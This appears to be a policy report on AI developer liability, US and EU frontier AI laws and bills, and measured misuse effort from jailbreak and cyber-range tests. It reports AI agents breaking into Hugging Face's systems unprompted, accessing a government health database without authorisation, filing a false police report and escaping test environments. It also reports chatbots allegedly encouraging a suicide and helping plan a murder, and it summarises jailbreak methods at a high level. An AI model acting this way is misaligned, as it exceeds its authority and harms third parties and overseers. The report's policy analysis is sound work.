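Strict liability would not solve this, and Ramakrishnan thinks it could make matters worse. A developer that runs its model as a service may have logs connecting the model to an attack. If it lets people download the model instead, victims may never find out which model the attacker used, so the developer can face less risk of liability for the more dangerous kind of release. A court applying negligence might at least find that kind of release careless, while strict liability ignores how careful the developer was. The institute's catastrophe bill would make developers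 liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a downloadable model, but somebody would still have to identify the model.

The product bill's rule on missing records would weaken the incentive to keep poor records. A developer could still avoid bad test results by testing less, although under the bill courts would also have to consider whether the testing was adequate. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate risks.

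### The water case under both rules

| Change to the facts | Negligence | The institute's catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|
| None: nobody read the alert | Liable if the victims prove causation, probably for only the $300 million | Liable without proof of carelessness, if the model caused the harm |
| The developer took every reasonable precaution | Not liable | Liable |
| The attacker had only learned ordinary programming from the model | Probably not liable | Possibly liable, depending on how the court reads "caused" |
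| The attacker downloaded the model and left no logs | The victims may be unable to identify the model | Same problem |
| The recoverable harm was $20 billion | Pays at most $5 billion | Pays at most $5 billion |

The two rules differ most when the developer was careful. Under the bill, the victims would then receive compensation, but a developer could be held liable even if its model had taught the attacker only ordinary programming.

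### Lawsuits over misuse by third parties

The closest real cases to the water example concern shootings. On 10 February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school that day sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has also sued, claiming that OpenAI staff flagged the user's messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused.

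OpenAI asked the court in December to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals and recommendations suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that the company had many signs of trouble from a single customer. A few days earlier, a federal judge had refused to put a blanket seal on her conversations, so the public may be able to judge some of this evidence.

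A widow has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

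Both disputes depend largely on whether the defendant owed a duty of care. OpenAI's staff allegedly recommended calling the police, which would be a much more specific warning than any proved against the gun makers in *Hamilton*. But the plaintiffs mainly object to how OpenAI handled information about a dangerous customer, so a victory for them would not establish how capable a model can be before releasing it becomes unreasonable.

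### Lawsuits over harm to users

Suits by users and their families have gone further. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and was willing to treat the app as a product. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

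The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. This is an ordinary dispute about breach, and it supports Ramakrishnan's view that plaintiffs have good reason to look for evidence of carelessness even when the model's behaviour already seems damning.

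Other claims involve bad advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Causation can be simpler in such cases than in misuse cases, because no criminal act intervenes between the model's advice and the injury.

Some cases fit both groups. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If a court accepted that account, the malfunction doctrine might help the plaintiff even though someone else committed the crime.

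### Models acting on their own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone telling them to. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit say that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until days later.

Product liability is a poor fit for such an incident, because it generally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was using these agents internally. Negligence covers internal use, but not every kind of loss. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters somebody's database without damaging anything, which forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating and improving security. Existing tort law would not make the developer pay those expenses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would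 be crimes or intentional wrongs if people did them. To apply to an incident during testing, the duty would have to cover internal use as well as release.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Besides the July incident, the groups cite reports that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

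The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than negligence, and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Because they want a court order instead of damages, they do not have to wait for a catastrophe or worry about whether the companies could pay for one. But they are asking one judge to weigh the risks and benefits of an entire industry, which is far harder than deciding whether somebody should have read an alert. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

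Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the companies' own warnings, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs win, executives will have a reason to make fewer. Anthropic would find it harder to drop the warning about insurance, because companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks.

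## Reasonable care in frontier AI laws and bills

Victims who sue an AI developer must first persuade a judge that it owed them a duty of care. A legislature can settle that in advance by writing the duty into a statute. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have done this, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Since then, American states have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, without requiring them to keep those risks at a reasonable level.

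### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

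The developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. Before training, it had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

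A court would have judged the developer's care only if the state's Attorney General sued. The Attorney General could have sought an order to stop a violation without waiting for a catastrophe. Most penalties for developers would have applied only if a violation had resulted in injury, property damage, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones.

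To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have found the whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tugs. A state agency would have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which might gradually have made the standard more like a rule.

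SB 1047 measured uplift against a hypothetical person. It excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" elsewhere, so a developer probably could not have relied on obscure papers that only a specialist would find and understand. But the exclusion covered only information, and a model may help an attacker more by finding mistakes in his code than by giving him secret information.

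The bill also described an adversary, but only for attacks on the developer's own systems. It required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning expert attackers with significant resources and several methods. It had no similar description of the customers who might misuse a model. Two experts could therefore have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about whether the risk was unreasonable, if one imagined a teenager and the other a foreign intelligence service.

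Much would also have depended on how courts read the definition of critical harm. The attack in the water case caused $300 million of harm to people and property, so it would have passed the $500 million threshold only if lost business also counted as damage. The definition also required the model to have carried out the attack or given "precise instructions" for it, although a general clause covered other harms of comparable severity. Even if the attack fell short of critical harm, the developer might have had to pay a penalty, because its duty was to avoid an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm, and a breach of that duty could be penalized if it led to any property damage.

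### Objections and the veto

An earlier version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Opponents said developers would have to guarantee that no possible use could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill defined reasonable assurance as "not mean[ing] full certainty or practical certainty". The article says the misreading probably contributed to the removal of the phrase, which legislators replaced with "reasonable care".

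The opponents were right that nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though they misread the bill's text. Reasonable care suits that problem better because a court can judge what the developer did even if it cannot measure the remaining risk. The change also made the bill less novel, since negligence law arguably already requires developers to take reasonable care. SB 1047 still added a public enforcer, mandatory testing and a ban on some releases.

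A court order simply to take reasonable care could have been unenforceable because nobody could tell exactly what it required, which was Judge Tjoflat's reasoning in *LabMD*. The written protocol partly addressed this problem, because a judge could have ordered the developer to follow it, but that would not have helped if the protocol was too weak.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the same concern about models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. Yet the law Newsom signed a year later also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold cannot have been his only objection.

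He did accept that the state should act early. A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) quotes his veto message: "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or needlessly costly, but waiting for better evidence could, according to the analysis, leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the danger.

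### Disclosure in California and New York

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its frontier models. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

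*California SB 53* (2025) mentions care only in its opening findings, which are not enforceable. They state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The binding sections define a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A judge deciding whether a risk is unreasonable has to weigh it against the benefits of the model and the cost of precautions, but a risk can be foreseeable and material however useful the model is. SB 53 does not forbid developers from taking such a risk.

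One part of SB 53 does use the word "reasonable" to protect developers. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A court may therefore have to decide whether a company's description of its safety work was reasonable, without deciding whether the work itself was reasonable.

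This makes the law easier to apply, but it can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to read every misuse alert within a day, but its staff take three days. A rival promises to review alerts "as appropriate" and reads none for a month. The first developer has clearly broken its framework, while the second may not have, even though it was much less careful. In the water case, leaving the alert unread would violate SB 53 only if the developer had promised to read it or had misled the public about its monitoring.

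New York came closer to enacting a ban on unreasonable risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would have had to judge the risk before deployment, and a court could have reviewed that judgment if the state's Attorney General sued. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

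Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators first refused to weaken it this way, then won some improvements and agreed to a law largely aligned with California's. The negotiators removed the ban on deployment, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

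The enacted law still goes further than California's in some respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law, so regulators may be able to add detail before a disaster instead of leaving that to a court afterwards. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between the two laws minor but meaningful, and think it matters more that the laws have converged.

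### Illinois and the liability shield

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have departed even further from reasonable care. A developer that published safety reports would have been liable for catastrophic harm only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so carelessness would not have been enough. In the water case, leaving the alert unread may well be negligent, but it is hard to show that people knowingly ignored a warning they never saw, so the victims would probably have lost.

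OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it addressed the most serious risks while letting people use the technology, and could help avoid a patchwork of state rules. A liability shield might also make companies less afraid to investigate their own risks. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought a transparency law should make companies accountable, and this one would have freed them from most liability. A developer could have earned this protection from liability by publishing a report, whereas Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches requires a company to follow a recognised security framework.

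Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which did not include the shield and would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Illinois enacted neither proposal in that form. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a third bill, SB 315, which requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction had such a requirement, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

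*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) suggests that these laws could become a de facto national standard. The audit in the Illinois law makes it harder for a developer to pretend it kept its promises, and an auditor could also notice that a promise is too vague to check. But a finding that the developer followed its framework does not show that the framework was good enough. SB 1047 would have required both an audit and reasonable care, so the auditor's report could have helped a court decide whether the framework was good enough.

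### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by early December 2026, but its members had proposed several ways to judge what developers do.

| Proposal | What it mainly relies on | Who would judge, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonableness | A court, after harm |
| Senate draft reported in September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block models | The government, before release, with a challenge in federal court |
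| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and independent verification | Independent organisations, with a federal regulator able to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Prior approval | A federal regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government-set standards, plus liability | Government evaluators, before internal or external deployment; courts, after harm |

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes the most traditional approach. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue over a defective design. The claimant would have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and that omitting this design made the product not reasonably safe. This resembles the Sedona test for data security. A victim could easily describe an alternative if the developer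 had released a model without a filter that its competitors used to block requests for malware. But if nobody knew how to build a safer model with the same abilities, the victim might have no alternative design to propose, even if releasing the model was unreasonable.

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a different duty of care. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

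The exact wording will matter because a duty to design with the goal of preventing a catastrophe could require less than a duty to take reasonable care. A company can sincerely pursue that goal and still be careless. The reported draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act builds on those state laws. The July 2026 version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It also used the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which leaves as much to the judge as "reasonable care" does. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,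 Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main House and Senate proposals, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so legislators should not try to write perfect rules and freeze them. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. His argument depends on that accountability, because if developers could choose their own verifier and verifiers faced no consequences for missing a danger, competition might favour the most lenient one.

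Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The Act would also use independent verifiers, and they think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval in advance avoids hindsight bias and does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a catastrophe. But the regulator still has to decide how much risk is too much, with no accident to learn from and a company waiting to launch its product.

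Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, released a discussion draft on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

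A government standard would give developers clearer notice than "reasonable care", if the agency could write one. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. During those 18 months, regulation under the draft would depend mostly on the undefined idea of unacceptable danger.

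The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would clearly cover an agent that broke into another company's systems without instructions. It might not cover ordinary misuse, because a model that helps a customer write an attack program may be doing what its user intended and what its developer built it to do.

An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework proposed until then but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. None of the three bills in the December comparison would override stronger state laws, so a state could still add a duty of reasonable care.

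In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The European code of practice

European law also leaves much of the decision to developers, but it gives a regulator more room to question what they decide. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

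Under the code, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what its model can do, explain why they are appropriate, and allow a margin of safety for mistakes and changes. It may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. The developer makes this judgment before release, and the European Commission's AI Office can then examine its reasoning.

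Suppose two developers test equally capable models and find that 20 per cent of novices can complete a simulated attack with the model's help. If one has set its limit at 10 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, the first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can go ahead. Both may be following the code, unless the AI Office decides that the second developer's justification is inadequate. The AI Office would at least have a limit set in advance to assess, which an American jury applying "reasonable care" would seldom have.

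CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks. There is less agreement on how much misuse risk is acceptable. Neither the European code nor the state laws set a single level that every developer must stay below.

### From care to disclosure, and partly back

The turn towards disclosure was partly political. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the shift in state bills from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. By the time Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, the White House had also threatened, in an executive order, to sue states that regulated AI and withhold federal broadband money from them. A law requiring companies to publish documents was easier to defend than one that might keep a popular product off the market.

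Disclosure also made sense given how little lawmakers knew. An official can check whether a company published a framework, followed it and reported an incident on time without determining how dangerous the model is. The documents may also show legislators what precautions exist and what they cost, which they would need to know to write a better standard. How well this works depends largely on enforcement. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

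Events in 2026 made disclosure alone look less adequate. Bullock dates a shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. In November, Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

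The duty of care in the Senate draft is one sign that lawmakers are returning to the approach of SB 1047. Another is Trahan's CLAIM Act, proposed in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The model bills that the Future of Life Institute published in July also rely on lawsuits.

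Trahan's two proposals could work together. The FRONTIER Act would produce safety frameworks and verifiers' reports but would not set a binding level of safety. The CLAIM Act would bring more cases to court, where judges could use those documents as evidence to compare a developer with its competitors. The court would still have to decide how skilled and persistent an attacker the developer should have planned for.

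## How much effort it takes to misuse a current AI model

A court or regulator deciding which attacker a developer should plan for would need to know how much effort misuse takes today. An attacker must first get the model to help, which usually means defeating its safeguards, and then use that help to breach the target. Testers have measured both kinds of effort, but mostly in separate tests on different models.

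Suppose it costs J to defeat a model's safeguards and B to attack one target with the model's help. If the same way past the safeguards keeps working, attacking n targets costs

J + nB

Strong safeguards therefore deter someone with a single target the most. ENISA's points system for smartcards similarly scores devising an attack separately from repeating it.

### Getting past the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its safeguard tests, experts pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's rules. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply most of the time.

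AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long an expert took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The first system took 10 minutes, because a weakness that was already public could still be exploited. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

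The fortyfold difference comes from one pair of systems and one subject, so it does not show that safeguards in general improved that much. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. AISI also found that a model that resisted requests about biology was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded.

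In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. In a negligence case, if one developer's model resists the same requests for seven hours and a rival's for 10 minutes, a judge could compare them much as Hand compared tugs with and without radios. The judge would still need to know what the better safeguards cost and how many harmless requests they block.

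AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else has published, and somebody had evidently published the 10-minute one. Expert time may also become less of an obstacle, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

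Developers also publish their own safeguard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a fixed set of jailbreak attempts and attempts spread over several turns of a conversation. The success rate of a single attempt can be misleading because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63 per cent. If the developer closes the account after 10 failures, that chance falls to just under 10 per cent, and the attacker needs another account to continue. The speed of a developer's response can therefore matter as much as its model's refusal rate.

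### Breaking into a hardened network

Testers measure the second part of the effort with a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. At the end of 2025, AISI reported that models rarely got through the second or third of nine stages in one of its ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

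AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review its design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes its separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The models started with access to the network but no passwords. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the research domain and gave them no further guidance.

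| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find out how the defences worked, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

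The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which rules out a success rate below about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even at that rate, an attacker paying $168 per run would spend an average of about $215 per success. Uncertainty about the success rate therefore hardly changes the cost of a successful attack on this network.

How well the result applies to other networks is far less certain. Several conditions in Zero Energy probably made the attack easier. Automated software protected the computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A badly configured router also let the models skip part of the intended route. But most organisations have more for an attacker to exploit, including old equipment and employees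 who can be tricked. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The test also targeted office computers. An attacker who controls a company's Windows network may need different skills to damage a pump or open a circuit breaker. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a model can break into a well-designed business network with nobody watching, but weaker evidence that it can sabotage a water plant.

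### Combining the two costs

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the costs in the table cover only B. As a rough illustration, suppose an expert charges $200 an hour and takes seven hours to defeat the safeguards. J is then $1,400, compared with $168 for B.

| How long the jailbreak lasts | Total cost of attacking 100 targets | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|
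| Until the attacker has finished | $18,200 | $182 |
| 10 targets | $30,800 | $308 |
| 1 target | $156,800 | $1,568 |

The hourly price is invented, and the seven hours come from a biology test of an earlier model. But the example shows that safeguards add little to the cost of a large campaign unless the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. Developers may notice a jailbreak more easily when it is used for a cyberattack than for biology questions. Extracting a few forbidden answers can take only minutes, while an attack that runs for 15 hours gives monitoring software many more chances to detect it.

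J falls to almost nothing once a downloadable model can do the same work. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced at the start of September, a downloadable model could match it between January and April 2027. Astra's safeguards would then have given defenders a few months to find and fix their weaknesses, a delay AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

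### Cryptography and estimates of effort

Testers can look for flaws in safeguards and networks, whereas trust in encryption rests mainly on an estimate of how much effort an attack would take. An attacker can in principle recover a secret key by trying every possibility, but that would take far too long. For most widely used methods, nobody has proved that no faster attack exists. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed.

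Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who can perform a trillion steps a second would need about 10 billion billion years to complete it. If somebody then discovers an attack that takes only 2⁶⁰ steps, the same equipment could complete it in 13 days. The discovery would not change the system, but it would show that everyone had overestimated its strength.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, each while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed before anyone noticed them. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies had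 told the US government, which called for a faster move to those standards. Both now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

They have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot work out how much effort an attack would now take. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives more detail about an earlier discovery. It describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

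Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method is more dangerous than a flaw in one company's network because it affects everyone who uses that method. Once someone has found it, attacking each further target could take little effort.

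The case also shows that relying on a security measure can quickly become unreasonable. A power company that used the affected cryptography in 2025 was following accepted practice. If the company ignored the government's advice and still used that cryptography in 2030, it would have much more trouble defending itself.

### Which attacker developers assume

AI developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the leading developers' industry body, compares four ways to set this threshold. The first is a limit on training compute, which is the easiest to measure, but more compute doesn't always mean more danger. The second is a limit on risk itself, which is the right thing to measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Most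 developers use the third, which is based on what the model can do. Meta uses the fourth, which is based on the harmful outcomes the model could bring about.

The table summarises six companies' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

| Company | Assumed attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Help materially, beyond other public tools, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use |
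| Anthropic | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | None for its first threshold, since the attack is automated | Break into a company-sized network protected according to best practice |
| Microsoft ("High") | Low to medium skill | Help meaningfully with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
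| OpenAI ("Critical") | Somebody who supplies only a general goal, or nobody at all | Carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, or find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many critical systems |

Most of these thresholds depend on either how much the model helps people with little expertise or whether it can carry out an attack by itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the companies have not agreed on what makes help "significant" or "material", or on what counts as best practice in security. OpenAI's lower threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets. Applying a company's own rule therefore still requires judging what is reasonable.

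The companies' frameworks generally do not discuss what expert attackers could do with a model, although Microsoft's highest threshold covers a well-resourced expert attacking hardened targets. The Forum suggests that experts may gain less from AI at first, though they could do the most harm. It is unclear how to compare a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that helps a single group carry out a huge attack.

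The Zero Energy test comes close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the models received a general goal, devised new techniques and defeated a hardened network. According to Constantin, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached that level. The test is less informative about Amazon's threshold, which depends on how much a model helps a moderately skilled person. A model that needs no help could presumably help such a person, but AISI did not measure how much.

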